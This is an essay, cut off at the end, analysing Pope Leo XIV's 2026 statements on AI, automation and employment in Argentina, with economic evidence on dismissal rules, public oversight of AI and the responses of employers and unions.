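Leo's word *desregulada* implies that automation would threaten fewer jobs if governments regulated it. Laws on AI are too recent for good studies of their effect on employment, and most deal with safety, privacy or discrimination, not the number of jobs. Italy provided a brief test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. The block was too short to affect employment, but it showed that people can easily evade a national ban on software.

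Physical machines, such as self-service petrol pumps, are easier to ban. New Jersey still forbids drivers to fill their own tanks, and Oregon did so for decades. Argentina required attendants until January 2025, when Milei's government legalised self-service. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek (2017) found that American stations with self-service employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, so a ban does preserve jobs. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo (2000) estimated that the American bans raised prices by about three to five cents a gallon. At a station that sells a million gallons a year, drivers would pay an extra 30,000 to 50,000 dollars to keep perhaps one or two people at work. Whether that is too much depends partly on how much unemployment harms a person beyond the lost wage.

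Rules on dismissal are more common than bans, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. From the 1970s, many US state courts let workers sue employers who had broken an implied promise of job security. Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab (2006) found that this lowered the share of people in work by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points in those states. This is probably because employers hesitate to hire people they may not be able to dismiss. James Heckman and Carmen Pagés found a similar pattern in Latin America, with young people losing most. Studies of richer countries often find little effect on total employment, but they consistently find that strict rules reduce both dismissals and hiring.

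To protect jobs, Argentina took the extreme step of banning most dismissals from March 2020 until the end of 2021. Registered employment held up better than many economists had feared, but the state also paid part of the wages at many firms, so the result can't be attributed to the ban alone.

There is better evidence for paying firms to keep workers, at least for short crises. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) studied an Italian scheme that topped up workers' pay when their employer cut their hours during the recession after 2008. Firms that could use it kept more of their staff, but the effect disappeared once the subsidy ended. Such a scheme suits a factory waiting for orders to return, but it is a poor fit for an office that has bought software to do the same work permanently, because the state would have to pay for as long as it wanted the job to exist.

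A rule on dismissal would do nothing for the people most affected by AI if firms adapt mainly by not hiring beginners, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Industrial robots had a similar effect in Germany, where Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in new roles, while fewer young people got factory jobs. New jobs in services made up for the losses in manufacturing. A strict Argentine law might protect a 45-year-old bank clerk but make it harder for a 22-year-old to get the same kind of job.

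Any such law would also need inspectors, but the labour secretariat has cut 70 per cent of its staff, according to *La crisis del mercado laboral detrás de la revolución del monotributo* (Balinotti, 2026). Informal workers have no registered contract for an inspector to check.

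## Who should decide how AI is used

Leo thinks society as a whole should decide how AI is used, and that the firms that build it should take part without making the final decision. Rules on self-service petrol pumps or dismissals also assume that people outside a company may limit how it uses machines. Leo did not develop his view at the UCA, but he had argued for it in *Magnifica humanitas* and in several addresses between August and October 2026.

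### Babel and Jerusalem

*Magnifica humanitas* opens with two stories from the Bible. In Genesis, people who speak one language start building a city with a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and they scatter. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem in about 445 BC and finds its walls in ruins. Priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and merchants each repair a stretch, many in front of their own houses, and they finish in 52 days. During the work, the poor complain that they have had to pledge their fields to get grain, and Nehemiah makes the creditors return the fields.

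According to the Jesuit magazine America (2026), Leo uses Babel as a warning against technological arrogance and Nehemiah as a model of ethical reconstruction and solidarity. Nehemiah's wall suits his purpose because people of many trades built it, and each had a stake in the section outside their own home. The story is a poorer guide to who should make decisions. The families shared the labour, but Nehemiah had inspected the ruins by night and settled on his plan before he told them, and his authority came from a foreign emperor. At Babel, the builders all seem to have agreed. Their fault was their aim, and a vote would not have stopped them. The stories therefore give more support to a claim about what AI should be for than to one about who should control it.

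In paragraph 106 of his encyclical, Leo calls for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility. He adds that asking for slower adoption of AI can be a form of care for people and need not mean opposing progress. *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026), a column in The Objective, complains that he spends almost the whole encyclical warning against Babel and explains very little about how to rebuild Jerusalem. That is a little unfair given these proposals, but Leo does not say who would write the laws, who would appoint the overseers or what the overseers could forbid.

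### Private power and weak states

Leo's case for outside control starts from the claim in his encyclical that "control over platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power" lies with major economic and technological actors, not with states. He writes that these actors set the conditions for access, decide what is visible and shape who can take part. Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, quotes this passage and sees in it the problem he calls "technological power without governance". Leo objects on grounds of subsidiarity, because companies impose such arrangements from above without explaining them, while Risse's objection rests on accountability and rights. Since both identify the same problem, a reader can accept the diagnosis without accepting any Catholic doctrine.

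He returned to the subject twice in August 2026. On 21 August, in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he told a network of Catholic legislators that their task is "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and require transparency, with oversight at local, national and international levels. He also warned that poorer countries could come to depend on richer ones for technology, which he called a possible new form of colonialism.

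A week later he received members of an international institute for the study of public administration. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (2026), he regretted that AI tools are concentrated in the hands of major economic and technological players, and said that the State "struggles to regulate" them. Many of his listeners study or run the public offices that would have to regulate AI. MercoPress reports in *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence* (2026) that he spoke of a "small number" of such players, but those words are not in the Vatican's text.

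The remark is truer of some states than of others. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities, and the European Union can fine the largest AI developers a share of their worldwide turnover. Argentina has far less leverage because it is a small market, and many of its firms would lose a tool they use every day if a foreign company withdrew its model to avoid a local rule.

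### The call for international institutions

On 30 October, nine days before he landed in Buenos Aires, Leo spoke at the Vatican to a conference on the future of AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark attended.

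Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists his five points. The first four are that the future of AI is not fixed, that machines are tools and not persons, that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that technology must serve the common good. The last is that many of the ethical principles are already known, but institutions to apply them are missing, particularly international ones. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he called the need for these institutions the most urgent challenge. He asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*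 adds that the lack of progress made him uneasy.

Díaz reported the appeal to Argentine readers on 3 November, shortly before the Pope arrived, in *El Papa León XIV advirtió que el desafío más urgente de la*, describing it as a demand for international bodies to supervise the technology. It went further than his earlier statements. In July 2025, a message sent on his behalf to a UN summit had urged leaders to set up a network for the governance of AI (National Catholic Reporter, 2025). A network may only exchange information, whereas oversight with remedies requires somebody with the power to investigate and order compensation. However, in the published reports of the October address, he does not say whether he wants a new UN agency, who would pay for it or what it could do to a company that ignored it.

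### The argument for a public say

Leo's position depends on three claims. First, AI affects many people who never chose it, such as an applicant whose CV goes through ranking software or a town whose main employer automates its offices. Second, the firms that build AI answer to their owners and must keep up with competitors. Third, people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them, directly or through someone who answers to them. If all three are true, the firms should not decide alone how AI is used.

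Developers can reply that they care about more than profit, and some have adopted unusual legal structures to prove it. But competition limits how far they can act on good intentions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team had a reason to skimp on safety, and adding more teams could make a disaster more likely. A developer that wants another six months of testing may skip it because a rival is about to release a model. A rule that binds both would let the careful developer wait without losing its customers, so even well-meaning companies may need rules from outside.

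The claim that people should have a say in whatever affects them is the most open to attack. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Similarly, a new bakery may ruin the one across the street, but the old baker has no right to forbid it. On this view, people can fairly demand that a company respect their rights and keep its contracts, but being affected by its decisions doesn't entitle them to a share in making them.

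Nozick's example defeats the argument if it rests only on effects. But Leo's passage on power contains a better version, which is that some companies set rules for other people. The woman in Nozick's example does not govern her suitors, but a company whose software screens most job applicants in a city comes much closer to governing those applicants, because it sets the conditions on which they can find work and they cannot easily go elsewhere. Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) makes a related argument that employers exercise a kind of unaccountable rule over their staff that liberal societies would never accept from a state. Leo's version applies to fewer decisions, so a bakery could still buy a faster oven, or software to plan its deliveries, without asking anyone.

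Having a say in how AI is used is also less than having a veto. On 30 October, Leo asked for decisions that people can examine and challenge, and he counts developers among those who will shape the outcome. In a post on X the same day, he wrote that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). Rejecting an application is a strong power, but it falls well short of putting the state in charge of research.

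### Who could have that say

Legislatures have the best claim to settle general questions, because voters can remove their members. They can ban a use of AI, as the EU did in February 2025 with software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. But legislatures are slow, and few of their members could judge whether a particular system works. Regulators can employ specialists and inspect a company's records, as Italy's data protection authority did before it fined Glovo's Italian arm, but voters have much less control over regulators.

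Courts act mostly after something has gone wrong, but they can make a government or a company produce evidence. A court did this in Buenos Aires. In 2019 the city began using facial recognition in its streets and stations to find fugitives, and the police held one man, Guillermo Ibarrola, for nearly six days over a robbery by someone with the same name. A judge suspended the system in 2022, after the court's inquiry found that officials had requested data on about seven million people from the national identity register, although the list of fugitives had fewer than 50,000 names.

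Workers know things about a system that neither its maker nor a judge can see, such as whether a delivery schedule leaves time to climb the stairs. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the council has also been able to bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. But a works council represents the firm's employees, so it has little reason to defend customers, or applicants whom the software rejected.

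Leo's list includes "informed users", who can refuse a product. That power is weakest where it would matter most at work, because employers choose the hiring software and applicants cannot choose a different product. International bodies are useful for harms that cross borders and for rules that each country would adopt only if the others did, but they are the furthest from the people affected.

Subsidiarity implies a rough division of decisions among these groups, though Leo does not rank them. Staff and managers can decide how an app schedules shifts. National law has to specify when an employer must give reasons for a dismissal, because staff at a single workplace could not enforce such a rule against their own management. Only governments acting together can restrain a weapon, or a model that criminals in one country could use against hospitals in another.

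### Objections to public control

**Regulators know less about AI than developers do.** AI companies pay their staff far more than governments do and see their systems first, and even they cannot fully predict what a new model will do. Rules written without enough knowledge may ban something harmless and miss a real danger. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what will go wrong, and that by the time it knows, change has become difficult.

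Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by making companies disclose what they know and by testing systems themselves. Britain set up a government institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Inspecting a system also takes less knowledge than designing one. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too much on the company. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the aircraft's safety assessment, and Boeing did not fully explain how its new flight-control software worked. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulators' disadvantage is a good reason to pay for expert staff, but a weak reason to leave the choice to firms, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question.

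**Rules can entrench large firms.** A company with a hundred lawyers can handle a new reporting duty that would put a company with ten employees out of business. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15 per cent in the short run. The market for those suppliers' services became 17 per cent more concentrated, to Google's advantage.

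This should trouble Leo more than it troubles most supporters of regulation, because he complains about concentration. Legislators can limit the problem by exempting small firms from the heaviest duties, as California did in a 2025 law on advanced AI that applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Leaving the market alone would not keep it open either, because most companies already can't afford the computing power to build the largest models.

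**States can abuse control over AI.** A government that can approve a chatbot can also control its output. China's 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. A libertarian can add that an abusive state is harder to dislodge than a dominant company, which may lose its customers in a few years, because the state has police and prisons to keep itself in power.

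Leo accepts part of this. He told the legislators that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values built into AI, and that must include a government's own. The uses he singled out on 30 October, placing people on target lists or in border-control databases, are mostly carried out by states. He wants oversight to be independent and spread over several levels. The Buenos Aires case suggests that this can work, since a judge stopped something the city government wanted. But it works only where judges can defy the government, and Leo offers very little to people who live elsewhere. There, giving the state more power over AI could well make matters worse.

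**A country that regulates alone loses investment.** Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that young technology companies in the EU raised less money relative to American ones after its data protection regulation took effect. Investors have even less reason to accept rules in a small country, and Milei's government hopes to attract them by regulating little.

This objection is serious for strict rules on building AI, because a developer can train a model almost anywhere, but it is much weaker against rules on use. A supermarket that wants cashiers in Rosario has to hire them there, whatever the law says about its software. The EU can also influence how companies operate abroad, because many find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, as Anu Bradford described in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Argentina could not do this by itself, which is a practical argument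 for the common standards Leo asks for. If neighbouring countries adopted the same rule, a company would gain little by moving from one to another.

**The Church has no technical authority.** Fortune (2025) pointed out early in Leo's papacy that the Vatican has no regulatory power, and his degree in mathematics does not make him an expert on neural networks. He also goes beyond ethics. On 28 August he asked whether people will still be able to control these machines, a question engineers are better placed to answer.

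Leo's defenders can point out that, according to Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026), he has said the encyclical came out of listening to people who work with AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation on 25 May, and in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) the Pope thanked him and accepted his invitation to keep talking. These conversations help the Church get the facts right, but they expose it to the same risk as a regulator that learns about AI from the companies it is supposed to judge. The better defence is that moral questions do not require technical authority. The Pope has no special knowledge of how a model works, but an engineer's technical knowledge does not settle what a society owes to a dismissed clerk. Non-Catholics have no reason to defer to the Pope or to engineers on that question, and can judge Leo's arguments as they would anyone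 else's.

### International moves in November 2026

Two appeals for international action followed his within a month, and neither is binding. On 9 November, the day of the UCA speech, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that breaks its word would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. The Paris Call gives outsiders commitments to hold companies to, but each company still decides for itself when testing is appropriate, which is the arrangement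 Leo objects to.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is very close to what Leo had asked for, and it adds a deadline. But a Secretary-General cannot oblige governments to act, and even if the General Assembly adopted the framework, its resolution would only be a recommendation. To make the framework binding, governments would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

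Weapons are the one area where both Leo and Guterres have asked for binding law. In a joint statement in August, which Silverman quotes, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross urged states to use a review conference in Geneva in November to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Leo asked the same conference to move towards a ban. States there decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that nearly all the others want.

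David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law. That fits Leo's view that the principles exist but the institutions are missing. The nearest thing to a general treaty on AI is a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. Argentina and the Holy See took part in the negotiations. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it lets each one choose how to deal with private companies.

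## What he asked of governments, employers and unions

Leo asked different things of governments, employers and unions, all in general terms, and left the details to them. Most of his listeners at the UCA could change something in their own organisation long before governments agreed a treaty on AI.

### Work as a test of government policy

Leo wanted access to work to remain a priority of public policy and to be a criterion for judging any model of development, according to InfoVaticana's *El Papa, ante empresarios y sindicatos en Argentina* (2026). The second demand is stricter, since almost every government calls jobs a priority. Under it, a programme that lowers inflation while registered employment falls has failed on one count, however well it does on the others. Article 75 of Argentina's constitution already makes Congress responsible for job creation and worker training, in the same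 clause as productivity.

He also asked for stable policies that favour full employment. Economists usually take full employment to mean that nearly everyone who wants a job at the going wage can find one fairly quickly, though some people are always between jobs. A government can pursue it through public works, training, cheaper credit or lower taxes on hiring, and Leo didn't choose among them. Stability is a particular concern in Argentina, where new presidents have often reversed their predecessors' economic policies. A company will hesitate to begin three years of subsidised retraining for its clerks if it expects the next government to cancel the subsidy.

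The economy, the market and the state should do this "subsidiarily", he said. Subsidiarity requires larger bodies to leave smaller ones to do what they can, and also to help them (the Latin *subsidium* means help). Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, when Mussolini's government was suppressing independent associations in Italy, so he was mainly worried about the state. Leo applied it to business as well. In El Pregonero's text, "neither the State nor the large corporations" should absorb the initiatives of local communities and intermediate groups.

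Suppose a union and some employers in Rosario run a good training centre for clerks whose jobs are disappearing. Under subsidiarity, the national government should help pay for the centre rather than replace it with a programme run from the capital. Similarly, a hospital chain should let the nurses on a ward arrange their own shifts if they do it well, even if the chain owns software that could schedule them from head office. But subsidiarity doesn't settle who is capable of what. A minister who wants to close a training programme can argue that companies should do the training, and a union leader can reply that companies have never done it.

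In September 2026 Leo backed six initiatives on the impact of AI, part of an international agenda. Perfil reports that they deal with automation and jobs, care work, young people and regions. These are sensible priorities. The clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among young Americans in exposed occupations, and people will still need care even if offices employ fewer workers. The regional theme matters in Argentina because a programme designed around the national unemployment rate would be too small for greater Rosario, where the rate is much higher. The Pope's support doesn't oblige any government to pay for the initiatives.

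### Property, profit and "structures of sin"

Leo told employers that people are "not absolute owners, but custodians" of a legacy they must share justly, according to InfoVaticana. The social function of property, as he uses the term, means that people may own things privately but must use them in ways that also serve others. The idea also exists in secular law. The American Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Argentina, allows the law to subordinate the use of property to the interest of society. A company that owns software may decide whether to sell it or switch it off, but on Leo's view ownership alone doesn't entitle the company to ignore how the software affects its staff.

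His harshest words were for companies that make profit their only criterion of success, each of which, he said, becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion". A structure of sin is a rule, habit or institution that grows out of many people's wrong choices and makes further wrong choices easier. John Paul II explained the term in his 1987 encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis* and named an all-consuming desire for profit as one of the main causes of such structures.

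A supermarket chain might pay branch managers a bonus for every job they cut. A manager who kept a slow but reliable older cashier would lose money and fall in the company's rankings, and the other managers would notice. The chain would end up getting rid of older workers, though nobody had set out to do so. In John Paul II's account, only people can sin, so the structure excuses no one. The people who designed the bonus are responsible, and so are those who could abolish it but don't.

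Leo's accusation applies only when profit is all that counts. He wasn't condemning profit as such, which John Paul II accepted as a sign that a business is working well. Employers might still object that competition forces them to act as if only profit counted. That is true in only some markets, and the phrase "structure of sin" doesn't help anyone identify which ones. Since the journey, Leo has again criticised a logic of profit that reduces people to cogs in the economy, as Canales (2026) reported on 27 November in *León XIV llama a denunciar las estructuras que generan miseria*.

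### Enrique Shaw's example

Leo used the example of Enrique Shaw to show that an employer can follow these principles and stay in business. He had made the same point with Shaw's example in a November 2025 message to Argentine industrialists, and at the UCA he repeated that message's statement that a company should be "a true community of people called to grow together".

Shaw came from a wealthy Argentine family and was born in Paris in 1921, according to Catholic News Agency (2025). He became managing director of Rigolleau, a large glassmaker south of Buenos Aires, and in 1952 he founded ACDE, an association of Christian business leaders. Juan Perón's government imprisoned him in May 1955. Doctors diagnosed him with incurable cancer in 1957, and he kept working until shortly before his death in 1962.

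Leo XIV (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, said that Shaw promoted fair wages, encouraged training, looked after his workers' health and helped their families with practical needs. Shaw also cared about profitability, which he saw as necessary for a humane company to survive. Leo asked the industrialists to judge a business partly by the human development and social cohesion it produces, but he didn't ask for any new law. An Italian Catholic newspaper commented that he was making the common good a task for everyone in society, not only the state (La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Leone XIV agli industriali*).

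Shaw's biographers also credit him with preventing the dismissal of about 1,200 workers after American investors bought into the company. This is the part of his life most relevant to automation, though much of what people know about him comes from admirers who want the Church to declare him a saint. He also ran his factory when high tariffs protected Argentine industry from imports. His example shows that a generous employer could prosper in a sheltered market, but it doesn't show whether an Argentine exporter could do the same today.

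ACDE's campaign for family allowances may be a better guide. If each employer had to pay extra to workers with children, it would have a reason to hire people without children. Argentina dealt with this in 1957 by setting up funds that all employers in industry and commerce paid into, so a father of six cost his employer no more than a bachelor. Shaw and his colleagues had seen that employers' goodwill lasts longer when their competitors share the cost.

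### Unions and the workers they leave out

Leo called unions "indispensable institutions" when they defend people without a voice and resist treating labour as a commodity. He then told them to look constantly to the "existential peripheries", by which he meant people with insecure or informal jobs or no job at all. CTA-T, a smaller union confederation than the CGT, put the words "the union is an indispensable institution" in the headline of its own report, without the conditions Leo had attached.

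Argentine unions have strong reasons to concentrate on registered employees. The law generally gives one union in each sector the right to negotiate for that sector's workers, and payroll contributions finance the health funds that unions run. A waiter paid in cash brings the union no contributions, and his employer can dismiss him for joining. A union that took Leo seriously might accept a smaller pay rise for its members in return for employers registering such workers. But its members could reasonably ask why they should pay for this, and its leaders need their votes.

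Uruguay has shown that unions can reach workers like these if the state helps. Domestic workers are about as hard to organise as any group because each usually works alone in a private home. Since 2008, their union in Uruguay has negotiated minimum pay for the whole occupation with a housewives' league that represents the employers. The government made this possible by including domestic workers in its system of wage councils, but left the bargaining to the two sides, which is close to what Leo means by subsidiarity.

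### A company that can automate half its back office

A hypothetical food wholesaler in Rosario has sales of 10 million dollars a year and a profit of 200,000. Forty clerks handle its invoices, orders and payroll, and each costs 15,000 dollars a year. Software that costs 60,000 dollars a year could do the work of 20 of them. The clerks have worked there for ten years on average, so severance at one month's pay per year of service would average about 12,500 dollars. Retraining a clerk for another job in the company costs 5,000 dollars. Four clerks leave at the end of each year anyway.

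| Choice | Back-office cost over five years |
| --- | --- |
| Buy no software | $3.00 million |
| Buy it and dismiss 20 clerks at once | $2.05 million |
| Buy it, dismiss nobody and leave vacancies unfilled | $2.70 million |
| Buy it, retrain 8 clerks at once for vacancies elsewhere in the company, dismiss nobody and leave back-office vacancies unfilled until 20 clerks remain | $2.20 million |

Leo's principles allow the company to use the software. In his encyclical he welcomes machines that take over repetitive work, which includes copying figures from invoices. But he also makes protecting employment the general rule. Dismissing 20 people at once saves only 150,000 dollars, or 30,000 a year, compared with retraining eight and waiting for others to leave. A company that chose dismissal for that amount, without asking the clerks about the alternatives, would find it hard to claim that it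 had any criterion besides profit.

If five more people type in invoices from home as self-employed contractors, they have no part in the negotiations. They have no right to severance, and the company can stop using them with an email. They are the workers Leo wanted unions to look for, and a union that negotiated only for the 40 clerks might agree to drop the contractors first. The government could pay for retraining that the company can't afford, and support people who leave before they have found other work.

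The principles leave several questions open, including how much profit the owners should give up and what happens if managers and staff disagree. Customers complicate the decision too, because if the wholesaler passes on its savings, poor families pay less for food, and those families are also part of the common good. It is doubtful whether a clerk kept on with almost nothing to do has work in Leo's sense. The retraining plan avoids dismissals, but all 20 jobs still disappear eventually, so 20 outsiders, many of them young, never get the jobs that would have opened up.

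Competition rules out some of these choices. Suppose a rival dismisses its surplus clerks and, in the second year, uses the saving to cut prices by 2.4 per cent. The wholesaler has to match the cut, which costs it 240,000 dollars a year. If it has kept all its clerks in the back office, it loses 40,000 dollars that year. If it has retrained eight, it still makes a profit of 80,000. The wholesaler can therefore afford to do something for its staff, but only up to a point, and a company with a thinner margin could afford less. A rule that also applied to the rival, such as a compulsory notice period or a training fund paid for by the whole sector, would let companies do more for their staff.

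### The objection that protecting jobs costs jobs

Many economists would warn that if a government turned Leo's requests into strict rules on dismissal, employers would hire less, and growth would slow because workers would stay longer in companies that make poor use of their labour. Hugo Hopenhayn and Richard Rogerson (1993) used a model of the American economy to estimate that a tax on job cuts equal to a year's wages would reduce total employment by about 2.5 per cent, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions.

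Daniel Funes de Rioja, a former president of the Argentine Industrial Union (UIA), made a related argument after hearing the Pope. He told Longy (2026), in *El mensaje del Papa revitalizó a la CGT, pero no hay paro*, that people cannot be included in society while informal work prevails over good jobs, and that old rules do not suit new realities, so labour reform is a way to adapt. Longy found it curious that he drew this from the speech, but the conclusion is understandable because Leo asked for bridges to informal workers, and rules that make registered employees expensive may be one reason why so many people have no contract.

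The reply is that dismissals have costs the employer doesn't pay. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. About five years later, they were still earning around 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. An employer who ignores such losses will dismiss too many people. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole (2008) therefore argued that companies should pay a tax on layoffs, roughly enough to cover the unemployment benefits. The tax would discourage layoffs but still allow them when the savings were large.

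Leo's words fit this approach at least as well as they fit a ban on dismissals. He asked for access to work, which a government can improve by helping people into their next job. Denmark does this by combining fairly easy dismissal with generous benefits and a lot of training. Training works slowly, though. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found small effects in the first year and larger ones after two or three. Denmark can pay for this because most of its workers are registered and taxed, which is not true of Argentina.

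Argentina's construction industry has a cheaper arrangement. Employers pay 12 per cent of a worker's wage into an account during the first year and 8 per cent after that, and workers take the money when they leave, whatever the reason. Employers can plan for the cost, so it is less likely to put them off hiring. But because they have already paid, the fund doesn't discourage them from dismissing workers, and the money can't replace the work.

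### How employers and unions responded

The employers' bodies praised the Pope and mostly avoided what he had said about profit. The Argentine Business Association, which represents the owners and heads of large companies, declared its "full adherence" to his message of peace, fraternity and encounter, according to Perfil's *Tras la visita del Papa León XIV, los empresarios piden una mesa* (2026). The UIA spoke of shared values. Vazquez (2026), in *La Mesa de Enlace participó del encuentro con el Papa*, reports that the farmers' organisations singled out his call for dialogue and his defence of private property. CAME, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, echoed the speech most closely, sharing his concern about unemployment and insecure work and saying the economy should not lose sight of social justice.

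Accounts of the mood in the hall differ. Longy, writing for a news site critical of the government, quotes a witness who saw well-known businessmen applauding uncomfortably when Leo said that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. *Trastienda en la UCA* (Galarza, 2026) says only that the speech surprised businesspeople and union leaders. Milei sent two representatives, including Sandra Pettovello, whose ministry is responsible for labour. A CGT leader, who was not a neutral observer, told Longy that she looked very uncomfortable in the front row.

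The Group of Six published the most detailed statement from business on 8 November, the day before the UCA speech. The group consists of the main associations of industry, farming, construction, commerce and banking, and the Buenos Aires stock exchange. El Día's *Tras escuchar al Papa, los empresarios pidieron una mesa de diálogo* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The group wrote that AI opens "extraordinary opportunities" and raises new questions, and agreed with Leo that technological development should serve people. It described a company as a community and promised to create formal employment, but gave no figures and accepted no limits on automation. It proposed talks with the state, the provinces, workers and civil society to agree on a few principles that would outlast each government.

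The CGT was more enthusiastic. Perfil's *La CGT respaldó el mensaje de León XIV y señaló siete coincidencias* (2026) reports that it published a document on 10 November listing seven points of agreement with the Pope. The CGT went further than he had on AI, demanding that workers and their representatives take part in decisions about introducing it into production. iProfesional's *La CGT se reunió con León XIV y le planteó la situación* (2026) reports that the CGT had already raised technology's effect on jobs with him in September. Gerardo Martínez, of the construction workers' union, complained that five groups monopolise the algorithms and called for a minimum of social protection during the transition.

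Perfil's account of the CGT document mentions the creation of formal jobs, but not Leo's request that unions reach out to informal workers. Juan Carlos Schmid, who heads a confederation of transport unions, had taken that request as a warning to union leaders like himself, according to El Retrato de Hoy's *Nos sentimos representados* (2026). He understood the Pope to be saying that unions must look after their own people but also look beyond them.

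Employers and the CGT both asked the government for talks. Leo had told employers, unions and international bodies in September that such dialogue must continue even when interests conflict, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV reclama ante empresarios, sindicatos y organismos internacionales un desarrollo* (2026). The two sides agree on the need to meet, but the CGT wants higher real wages and a say over new technology, while Funes de Rioja wants looser labour rules. A similar round in 2024 set a poor precedent, because the government opened it with employers but without the CGT, according to La Nación's *Empresarios y sindicalistas piden al Gobierno abrir una mesa de diálogo* (2026). The CGT had also put off a national march or strike for the sake of the visit. One of its three leaders told Longy that the Pope had said everything the unions had been saying, but was not going to come and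 solve their problems.

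## Popular movements and the demand for land, housing and work

Argentina's popular movements represent people who collect waste, grow vegetables on rented land, sell crafts at street fairs or cook in community kitchens. Most of these workers have no employer to bargain with, so the movements, which work partly like unions, usually negotiate with a ministry or a city government.

### From the 2001 crisis to a state wage

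The first of these organisations began in the 1990s, when unemployed people blocked roads to demand jobs. The economic collapse of 2001 left many more in the same position. The Dialog's *During Argentina visit, Pope Leo highlights dignity of work* (2026) tells the story of one of them, Mirta Franco Godoy. She had seven people to feed, and her family's odd jobs and sewing no longer brought in enough. She began collecting cardboard, which was easy to find because most Argentine waste went to landfill unsorted. She estimates that about 6,000 waste pickers now work in Buenos Aires.

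The *cartoneros* at first worked illegally in the capital, because a rule from the military dictatorship allowed only the city's contractors to collect rubbish. The city repealed the rule in 2002. Cooperatives of *cartoneros* later won agreements under which the city provides trucks and a monthly payment, and the members sell what they collect. Juan Grabois, then a law student, helped a group of *cartoneros* found the Movement of Excluded Workers in 2002. It later joined other movements in a confederation that became UTEP, the union of workers in the "popular economy". UTEP lacks an ordinary union's right to sign wage agreements, and its members usually have no employer.

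National support came mainly through two laws passed under the centre-right president Mauricio Macri. The first, in 2016, created a wage top-up worth half the minimum wage for people already working in the popular economy. The second, in 2018, suspended evictions from more than 4,400 informal settlements and set out a way for residents to get title to their homes. In 2020 the Peronist government that followed merged the top-up into a larger programme, Potenciar Trabajo, which paid about 1.2 million people by 2023. Recipients had to work or study for some hours a week, and a movement, a town council or another local organisation certified that they did.

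Milei's government split up the programme in early 2024 and removed the organisations from its administration. It also froze the payment at 78,000 pesos a month through the end of the year, although prices had more than doubled.

### The three demands

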